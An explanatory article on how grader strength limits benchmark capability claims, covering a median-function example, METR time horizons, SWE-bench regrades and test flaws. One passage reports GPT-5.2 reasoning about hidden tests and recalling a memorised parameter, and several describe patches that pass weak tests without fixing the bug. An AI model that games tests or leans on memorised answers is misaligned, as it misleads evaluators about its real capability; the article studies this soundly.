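# Evaluator-relative capability claims: how the strength of a test limits what a benchmark shows

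## What a capability claim depends on

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do some kind of task, such as repairing software or proving theorems. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer written requests with text or code. Developers, buyers and regulators usually base such claims on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for marking the model's answers, and its result is usually the share of tasks on which the answer passed.

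A benchmark score depends on the tasks, the marking and how the tester ran the model, though people tend to read it as a property of the model alone. The score can therefore change while the model stays the same. Weak marking overstates what a model can do, while faulty marking or too little effort to get the model to perform well can understate it. A three-line program can show how this happens.

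### One function, five tests

Suppose a tester asks a model for a Python function that computes the median of a list of numbers, and the model returns this:

```
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. The *statistics* page of the Python documentation says how Python's own median function behaves. It returns the middle value for a list with an odd number of items and the mean of the middle two for a list with an even number, and it raises a StatisticsError for an empty list. The tester uses five tests to check the function against these rules.

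| Input | Correct result | Function's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | pass |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | pass |
| 9, 4, 7, 1, 7 | 7 | 7 | pass |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 | fail |
| (empty list) | StatisticsError | a different error, IndexError | fail |

If the tester had stopped after three tests, they would have reported that the model can write a median function, with a perfect score as evidence. But the score showed only that the model wrote a function that finds the middle of some odd-length lists. The even-length list showed that the function does not compute medians in general, and the empty list showed that it also mishandles an input with no median. Adding these two tests lowered the score for the same code from three out of three to three out of five.

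Adding more tests does not necessarily help. The exercise site Invent with Python offers a small test suite for a median function, and most of it is a loop that shuffles the same nine numbers 1,000 times, checking the answer each time. Because nine is odd, the faulty function passes every one of these checks. It would pass 1,002 of the suite's 1,004 checks, or 99.8%, while giving the wrong answer for every even-length list whose two middle numbers differ. Bugs like this occur in real libraries too. CraigWelch (2020), in *Error in median()*, reported that the median function supplied with the programming language Euphoria returned 7 for the list 7, 9 and 9 for the list 9, 7.

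For an empty list, Invent with Python's suite accepts only None, while Python's own median function raises an error. Neither convention is a mistake, so nobody can mark that case until someone chooses a specification. The even-length case needs no such choice, because 5 is not the median of 1, 3, 5 and 7 under either convention.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Whatever decides if an output passes: a test suite, an answer key, a human judge, another model or a proof checker | The five median tests |
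| Evaluator | The whole set-up that produces a verdict: the tasks, the grader and the conditions under which the model runs | The request for a median function, the five tests, and a limit of one try |
| Test strength | The share of wrong outputs that a grader rejects | A suite that rejects 15 of 20 faulty median functions has a strength of 75% |
| Targeting | Which kinds of error the tasks and the grader serve to expose | An even-length list exposes a failure to average the middle two numbers |
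| False pass | A wrong output that the grader accepts | The faulty function, after the three odd-length tests |
| False fail | A correct output that the grader rejects | A grader that accepts only the text "4" rejects "4.0" |
| LLM judge | A language model that serves as the grader | A second model reads the function and replies "correct" |
| Elicitation | The tester's effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts | The tester lets the model run its own code and revise it |
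| Contamination | Exposure of a model in training to the test's questions or answers | The training text included a web page with the exercise and its solution |

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use "evaluator" for the person or AI system that assesses the outputs, which is closer to "grader" in the table. They also advise against using an LLM judge from the same family as the model under test, because such judges tend to favour their own kind of output. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, cites evidence that, more generally, changing the judge can change a score even when every answer stays the same.

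Strength and targeting are easy to confuse. The 1,000 shuffles are a strong test for functions that skip the sorting step, but they don't test how a function handles even-length lists. A strength figure therefore means little without a description of the wrong outputs it was measured against. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes targeting a test by starting from the claim. The tester specifies the capability, works out what the claim assumes and what a system would need to have that capability, and then checks whether the test can distinguish the capability from behaviour that merely resembles it. A benchmark fails this check if a system without the capability can pass the benchmark. For example, a request for a median function would fail the check for any model that had memorised a published solution.

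### What "solves 80% of coding issues" leaves out

In software, an issue is a bug report or a feature request. Coding benchmarks commonly give a model an issue and the project's code, then run tests on the change the model produces. The claim "The model solves 80% of coding issues" omits the range of tasks, the rule for success, the required success rate, and the help and budget the model had. An invented benchmark of 100 issues shows how much each of these details matters.

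A capability claim depends partly on the mix of tasks tested. If a model solves 57 of a benchmark's 60 small issues and 23 of its 40 large ones, it scores 80%. A company whose backlog is three-quarters large issues should expect it to solve about 67%, even if the model's skill at each size is the same.

Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, show the same sensitivity. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. In a March analysis, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, its top scorer at the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the tasks that METR had made public, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the gap came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems of a type the model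 does well on, and METR attributed it to the noise that a few tasks can introduce. Contamination could also produce such a gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates. When METR (2026) revised its task suite that January, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite.

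*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR widened the range again in November by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on the time-horizon measure remained exponential, but that models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

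A capability claim also depends on the rule for success. If "solved" means that the project's automated tests pass, the invented model scores 80. If 12 of those changes break something the tests don't cover, a rule that counts only working changes gives a score of 68. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

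Two models can have the same success rate but differ in consistency. One might solve the same 80 of 100 issues on every run, while another might have an 80% chance of solving each issue on each run. Both average 80 solved issues per run. If an issue counts only when the model solves it in three runs out of three, the consistent model still scores 80, but the other drops to about 51. Real models fall in between. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

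METR's statistical model makes the required rate an explicit setting. The predicted chance that a model succeeds on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any required rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is $h$. At $p = 0.8$ the bracket is one quarter, so the horizon is shorter. A forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" and "GPT-5 can do 25-minute tasks" therefore describe the same curve at different success rates. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken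 tasks could distort the result.

The remaining conditions are help and budget. If the erratic model gets three tries and any success counts, its score rises from 80 to about 99, while the consistent model's score stays the same. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and manages the exchange with the model. It chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough budget. Some help is easy to overlook, such as a hint that identifies the faulty function without supplying the repair (Sunehag 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). Sunehag also points out that people sometimes credit "the model" with the work of a larger system, in which another program checks the model's drafts and asks for new ones. Negative claims depend on these conditions just as much. *What Lies Beyond Perception*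 says that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the effort made to get the model to do it.

### A formal definition

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, build the range of tasks and the rule for success into the definition of a task. An item is a single instance, such as one question or one list of numbers. A task $t$ is then a pair $(Q_t, \phi_t)$: a probability distribution $Q_t$ over items, and a judging rule $\phi_t$. To test a model $f$, the tester draws an item $I$ from $Q_t$, collects the model's output $O_f(I)$, and records the verdict

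$$L = \phi_t(I, O_f(I)).$$

If $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its average is the model's error rate on the task. A capability is a summary of the model's verdicts over a stated family of tasks, such as the full list of error rates or only the highest one.

Their own example is addition. Each pair of whole numbers is a task by itself, and the rule marks an error when the output differs from the true sum. "Can add" in the worst-case sense then means no errors on any pair, which is far more than a good average over pairs that someone happened to sample. (Wu and colleagues go on to prove when a finite number of tests can certify such claims and when it cannot.)

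To apply the definition to the median function, let the items be lists of distinct numbers. If $Q_t$ contains only lists of odd length, the function's error rate is 0. If $Q_t$ draws lengths from one to ten with equal probability, the error rate is 1/2. If every list counts as its own task and the summary is the worst case, the error rate is 1. All three results are true of the same three lines of code, and they conflict only when someone leaves out the distribution or the summary.

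Because the judging rule is part of the task, a tester who replaces the grader has, strictly speaking, changed the task. A task defined this way gives no basis for calling its own grader wrong. To do that, we have to compare the rule in use with the rule people care about.

### Sound tests and complete tests

Sunehag supplies the comparison. Let $\widehat{S}$ be the set of outputs that pass the test and $S^*$ the set of outputs that meet the intended goal. A test is sound if everything that passes is right, $\widehat{S} \subseteq S^*$, and complete if everything right passes, $S^* \subseteq \widehat{S}$. A sound test has no false passes and a complete test has no false fails. The two errors pull a score in opposite directions:

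$$\Pr(\text{pass}) - \Pr(\text{right}) = \Pr(\text{false pass}) - \Pr(\text{false fail})$$

A sound test gives a score no higher than the model's true success rate on the items tested, and a complete test gives a score no lower than that rate.

Measured against Python's rules, the three odd-length tests are complete, because every correct median function passes them, but not sound, because some incorrect functions pass too. Adding the even-length list and the empty list makes the suite stronger but still not sound. Sunehag describes a lookup table that passes any such finite list of checks by storing the right answers to the tested inputs, and returns a wrong default for all other inputs. Invent with Python's suite is worse by Python's rules, because its one check on the empty list fails every function that follows Python's convention.

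Evidence for a capability is always relative to a test, because it consists of verdicts on particular items under particular conditions. Whether an output is correct, however, is often a plain fact. A median function that gives the wrong answer for 1, 3, 5 and 7 is wrong even if nobody tests it on that list. A tester whose grader is too coarse to catch the error won't notice it, because the pass looks just like one from an adequate grader. Some outputs, such as poems or research proposals, have no agreed specification, so the verdict depends more on the grader's standard. A correct output can also be weak evidence of a capability. If a model has memorised a correct median function, its output is right by any test but is still poor evidence that the model could write a function it had never seen.

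### Hard tasks and strong graders

A benchmark's reputation for difficulty doesn't indicate how strong its grader is. Adding two-digit numbers is easy, and a grader can check the answers almost perfectly. Writing a compiler is hard, but a grader that checks only whether the compiler runs without crashing is weak. Sunehag formally separates how much work it takes to pass a test from whether passing establishes that the goal was met.

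Harder tasks can make a weak grader's passes less trustworthy. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones. On 100 easy tasks, a model gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The grader accepts one of the wrong answers, so one pass in 91 is false. On 100 hard tasks, the same model gets 10 right and 90 wrong. The grader accepts nine of the wrong answers, so nearly half of the model's 19 passes are false.

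## Coding patches regraded with stronger tests

SWE-bench is one of the best-known benchmarks for AI software repair, and researchers have regraded its passing answers several times. Each time they kept the answers fixed and changed the tests, so any drop in scores came from the new tests.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a real GitHub issue and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The system under test is usually an agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The agent returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the project's files.

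The tests come from the pull request, the set of changes a human developer originally made to fix the issue. The agent doesn't see them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix, so they check that the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups.

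*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that the second group includes only tests from the files that the original pull request changed. The benchmark doesn't run the rest of the project's tests, even though a patch can break the features they cover.

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 professional developers to screen SWE-bench tasks, and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The developers looked for vague issues and for tests that would reject correct patches because they were too specific or unrelated to the issue. This screening was aimed at false fails, though OpenAI's later audit found that some remained. It did little to rule out false passes, where the tests accept an incorrect patch.

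### Tests written to confirm one fix

A developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that their own fix works, and has little reason to test for mistakes they didn't make. A benchmark uses the same tests to judge patches from many agents, and those patches can be wrong in ways the developer never considered.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A developer changed the format of the text that the function `escape()` produces. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that format before it processes web addresses, so the developer updated both. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()`. Trae's patch passed the developer's tests, which checked only the output of `escape()`, but failed a new test that ran the two functions in sequence and checked the final address.

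Patches that pass tests without fixing the bug are older than language models. Repair programs in the 2010s searched for any edit that made a test suite pass. According to Wang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most of the edits that passed amounted to deleting the faulty feature.

Larger test suites caught many more incorrect solutions to small programming problems. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, made new test inputs by randomly altering old ones and kept those on which known correct solutions agreed. This cut the rate of false passes in their dataset from 62% to 4%. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, about 80-fold. It generated inputs with a language model and random changes, and took the correct outputs from reference solutions. Li and colleagues report that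 pass rates fell by 15% to 20% on EvalPlus's strengthened benchmarks.

Patches to whole projects are harder to test in this way. A tester can run a short function on thousands of inputs and compare the outputs, but the behaviour of a patch may also depend on a database, a configuration file or code elsewhere in the project.

### Two regrades in 2025

UTBoost was an early attempt to add tests to SWE-bench. GPT-4o, a language model, chose where in a project new tests belonged and wrote them. The researchers ran these tests on the reference solution and the agents' patches, and two researchers reviewed every case where the results differed.

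One task was to make a function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers. The original test used data with gaps in both columns. An agent's patch removed the gaps from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths, so it passed that test but failed when only one column had a gap.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed new tests. They also found faults in the program that reads the test logs. For example, when a log entry ran over two lines, the program could record a stray comment as a test name. Correcting such faults, without adding any tests, exposed 79 patches on Verified that the benchmark had wrongly marked as passing.

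Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches from three agents and first ran all of each project's own tests on them. 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed. The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool in which a language model compares a patch with the reference solution and writes tests that one passes and the other fails. It found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference solution.

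A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, because an issue rarely specifies exactly how a fix should behave. The researchers checked 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for algebra. With a certain setting switched off, trying to create any point raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when there were none. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library now accepted points that had imaginary coordinates. An undecided case concerned Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users tried to save certain figures. With the agent's fix, a reloaded figure lost its link to the canvas it was drawn on, whereas the reference solution kept the link. The issue didn't specify which behavior the developers wanted.

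Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six points. The estimate assumes that the sample was typical, and it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. (METR has separately asked project maintainers whether they would accept patches that pass.)

### Wrong patches made on purpose

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) is the largest regrade of SWE-bench Verified so far, and it has the same first author as UTBoost. It combined two ways of finding gaps in a test suite. The more productive one was a form of mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s.

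In mutation testing, a tester makes small deliberate faults in a correct program and runs the test suite on each faulty copy, or mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the tester has found an error the suite would miss. Suppose a tester takes a correct median function and deletes the step that averages the two middle numbers. The result behaves like the faulty function in the earlier example and survives all three odd-length tests. The tester now knows to add a list of even length. The share of mutants a suite kills estimates its strength against that kind of fault. But some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no fair test can kill those.

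SWE-ABS first adds tests for code that the original tests don't run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then rereads the new tests and loosens any that merely copy the reference solution, such as a check on the exact wording of an error message. Another program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of those lines, GPT-5 writes tests that run them.

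A test can run a line without checking what the line does, so the second stage uses mutants, which are patches meant to pass the existing tests while being wrong. GPT-5 writes up to two per task. A majority vote of three model judgments decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution. On a sample of 100 mutants, the model's judgments of behaviour matched human ones 98% of the time. For each wrong mutant that still passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the reference solution passes and the mutant fails. If a harmless mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

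One mutant came from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix had to recognise the marker "NO" in any mix of capital and small letters. The mutant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests checked only the first two.

### The numeric password

The paper's main example is another Django task. Django can open a command-line program for a PostgreSQL database, and the issue asked developers to pass the password to that program through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Python requires the values of such variables to be text. The reference solution therefore converts the password:

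```
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Many agents left out the conversion:

```
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

| Password | Reference solution | Agents' version |
|---|---|---|
| the text "secret" | works | works |
| the number 123456 | works | Python raises an error |

The original test used only the text "secret" as the password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 failed when SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password.

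Each agent on the leaderboard submits one patch per task, so most of the top 30 seem to have made the same omission. They may share a blind spot, but the requirement was also easy to miss, because the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. An agent had to work out that someone might configure one. The crash is real, but how much it counts against an agent depends on how much a patch should handle beyond what the issue asks.

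### How far the scores fell

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected the 11,041 passing patches that the top 30 agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent, a version of Trae running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The second-place agent moved up to first with 65.4%.

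UTBoost's tests were run on the same patches for comparison. In the table, a task counts as strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass now fails. The rank correlation compares the agents' order before and after regrading. A value of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Added tests | Tasks strengthened, of 500 | Patches rejected, of 11,041 | Average fall, in points | Rank correlation |
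|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 disputed tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.22 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, with those tasks corrected | 251 | 2,184 | 14.56 | 0.82 |

(An appendix gives the last correlation as 0.79, but the rankings printed there work out at about 0.83.)

All 30 agents changed rank. Their original scores were within 8.4 points of one another, so modest differences in how much their scores fell were enough to reorder them. The paper also regrades a list on which every model uses the same simple command-line setup. Scores on that list originally ranged from 8% to 74.4%, and no model moved more than three places.

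Only part of the gap between 10 strengthened tasks and 251 comes from the difference in method. SWE-ABS used a newer model than UTBoost did, GPT-5, and showed it the reference solution when it wrote the tests. GPT-5's first batch of tests, written before it had information about unrun lines or mutants, already strengthened 190 tasks. The search for unrun lines raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. The 10 is also lower than UTBoost's own count of 26 tasks, which came from a different set of patches.

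Yu, Cao and colleagues then tried SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent at the time scored 45.89%. They strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 sampled tasks, and scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on Verified. The harder benchmark did not have stronger tests. However, the researchers sampled only from tasks that at least one agent had passed. Agents could not lose points on the tasks that none of them had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would be smaller.

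### Stronger tests or stricter ones

New tests can lower the score of a fixed set of patches, but they can't raise it. If $A(T)$ is the set of patches that pass every test in a suite $T$, then for any added tests $T'$

$$A(T \cup T') \subseteq A(T).$$

Bad tests can lower scores just as good ones can. A test that no patch could pass would bring every score to zero. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the added tests expect the correct behavior. A lower score could mean fewer false passes, more false fails, or both.

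SWE-ABS produced some tests that were stricter without being better at catching incorrect fixes. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The reference solution fixed the crash and also limited the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue didn't require that limit, but GPT-5 wrote a test that did, so the test would fail a correct fix that displayed longer text.

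Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this kind of fault in 53. They revised or removed the faulty tests before calculating their main results. They also reported results without those 53 tasks (the middle row of the table). Most of the effect remains: the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of those that had passed, and the average fall is 11.22 points. The other 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total, come from tasks whose tests the researchers had to repair by hand.

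The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. SWE-ABS doesn't directly estimate the second figure. Two of its authors classified 100 rejected patches, 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and the rest in smaller categories. But they had no category for correct patches, so the exercise doesn't show how often the tests rejected correct patches.

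Tests that catch more wrong patches can also reject more correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches. The tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most wrong patches (88.57%) but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones.

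One suite in that study was both too strict and too lenient. It required an error message for an empty setting, which neither the issue nor the official tests called for, and it didn't check the order of some addresses, which the official tests did. The study took its labels of "correct" and "wrong" from the benchmarks' official tests, so some of the "correct" patches that the new tests rejected may really have been wrong. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks with weak official tests, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Their figures are also for tests as an agent wrote them, without the manual corrections that SWE-ABS received.

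### Later audits

Other teams have since regraded SWE-bench Verified with different safeguards. Li and colleagues also used mutants, which are altered versions of the reference solution. Some came from fixed rules, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and others from a language model. For 77% of the tasks, at least one mutant passed all the original tests. To guard against new tests that were only stricter, the team rewrote the reference solution in ways that didn't change its behaviour and discarded tests that were sensitive to the rewriting. The remaining 1,014 new tests, covering 211 tasks, lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, a smaller fall than SWE-ABS found among its own top ten.

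Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TestJack* that nobody can anticipate every mistake, so their system writes tests for each patch after seeing it. One AI agent turns the task description into a checklist and writes a test for each requirement that the patch seems to violate. Each test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent then decides whether the task description requires the behavior being tested. If the description is ambiguous, the system can report a fault in the task instead of rejecting the patch.

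The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Verified with two attempts at each task. The audit rejected 61 of the model's 805 passing patches (7.6%), which lowered the score from 80.5% to 74.4%.

Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on three newer benchmarks, where it rejected 248 passing patches. Their audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. They argue that SWE-ABS derives expected behavior from the reference solution, so it can reject patches for choices the task leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error. SWE-ABS also did not reject about 90% of the patches that their audit rejected. The audit relies on AI judgment too, so it can't settle which was right in each case. A version of their system that reuses tests from one patch on others agreed with the full audit no more often than SWE-ABS did.

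| Study | Passing patches on Verified | Share judged wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | about 11% | Estimate from a sample checked by hand |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | 15% to 20% | Failure on new tests |
| Yao and colleagues | 805, from one agent | 7.6% | AI audit, with a failed test for each rejection |

All three studies found a substantial number of false passes. The rates may differ partly because of the agents, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes of this kind, and probably also because of the graders. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the differing patches by hand against the issue, and Yao and colleagues had an AI agent check each failed test against the task description. Both found lower rates than SWE-ABS did, so a figure of around one in ten is easier to defend than one in five.

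Yao and colleagues rejected a larger share of passing patches on newer benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rejected 29.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing patches, which lowered its score from 51.4% to 36.4%. On DeepSWE, they rejected 43.5% of passing patches, even though the benchmark's creators had written its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests from pull requests.

The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro have since revised it in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They judged that 34 of its 731 tasks had insufficient tests. In one, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. They dropped 33 of these tasks and added a single check to the other. Most of their other repairs dealt with unstated requirements and faulty grading software, which make correct patches fail. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642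 tasks. However, the maintainers wrote no other new tests, so V2 applies much the same checks to a patch's behaviour as the original did.

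## Tests that reject correct answers

The original tests on SWE-bench Verified accept some wrong patches and also reject some patches that fix the issue. In February 2026, partly for that reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew the recommendation because it had found similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

### What the first audit covered

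In the screening that produced Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes an unfair task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user pointed out that one method ignored its `copy` parameter and asked if they were missing something. To pass the test, a patch had to issue a warning with particular wording, including the version in which the parameter would disappear, and nobody could have worked out that wording from the issue.

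Some tasks like this survived the screening. By early 2026 the top score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

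| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other material flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

The first three rows add up to 82 tasks, or 59.4% of the 138 reviewed. That share is bound to be higher than in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified, but the true share of flawed tasks is probably higher, since the other 362 may include strict tests that o3 happened to pass.

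OpenAI described the 82 flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and models passed some of them. If all 82 had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, less than three points above the top score at the time.

### An unstated function name

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave this example and wanted the diagram to show that `a` was a string:

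```
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The developer who fixed the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Python runs this line before any of the tests in the file. If an agent has put the same logic in a function with another name, importing `get_annotation` raises an ImportError and none of the tests run. A patch that draws the right diagram therefore fails, as would a patch that does nothing. The issue never mentions the function, so an agent could only guess its name.

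One SymPy task has tests that cover too much. The developer's pull request fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The benchmark gives the agent only one of these issues, that the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $p$ divides $a$, but the tests check all three fixes. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given and then failed on the other two.

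### When a model remembers the fix

A model trained on the developer's fix may reproduce a function name that the tests require but the task doesn't state, in which case the test measures memorization. Suppose two models can write a correct fix for each of 100 tasks, but the tests for 20 of the tasks depend on an unstated name. A model that wasn't trained on the fixes, and produces none of the names, scores 80. A model that was trained on them, and reproduces half of the names, scores 90. Both should have scored 100, so contamination made the second model's score more accurate, but the ten-point gap between the models reflects only a difference in their training data.

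OpenAI noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was added in Django 4.1) and mentioned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

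Keeping SWE-bench out of GPT-5.2's training data would not have solved the problem, because the model could have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes. A human developer who had used the later version would have had the same advantage.

OpenAI then searched for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the fix, and had that model question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the issue for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude named the file and function changed in an Astropy fix and reproduced a comment from the code word for word.

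GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples it published. The exercise shows that the models had memorised some of the material. It doesn't show how often they used it when solving tasks normally, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many points contamination had added.

### The replacement had similar faults

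SWE-Bench Pro seemed to address both problems. People had added a list of requirements and interfaces to each issue, which should have covered details like the name of a new function. OpenAI also searched for contamination and found fewer and milder cases there, with no model reproducing a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of Pro that led the company to change its mind. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment, rating 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude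 any broken tasks among them.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

| Flaw | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which enforce details the prompt doesn't specify | Correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests enforce | Correct solutions fail |
| Misleading prompts, which contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Solutions that follow the prompt fail |
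| Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |

The reviewers differed most on low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main flaw in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 in the agent-assisted review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The prompt specified one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

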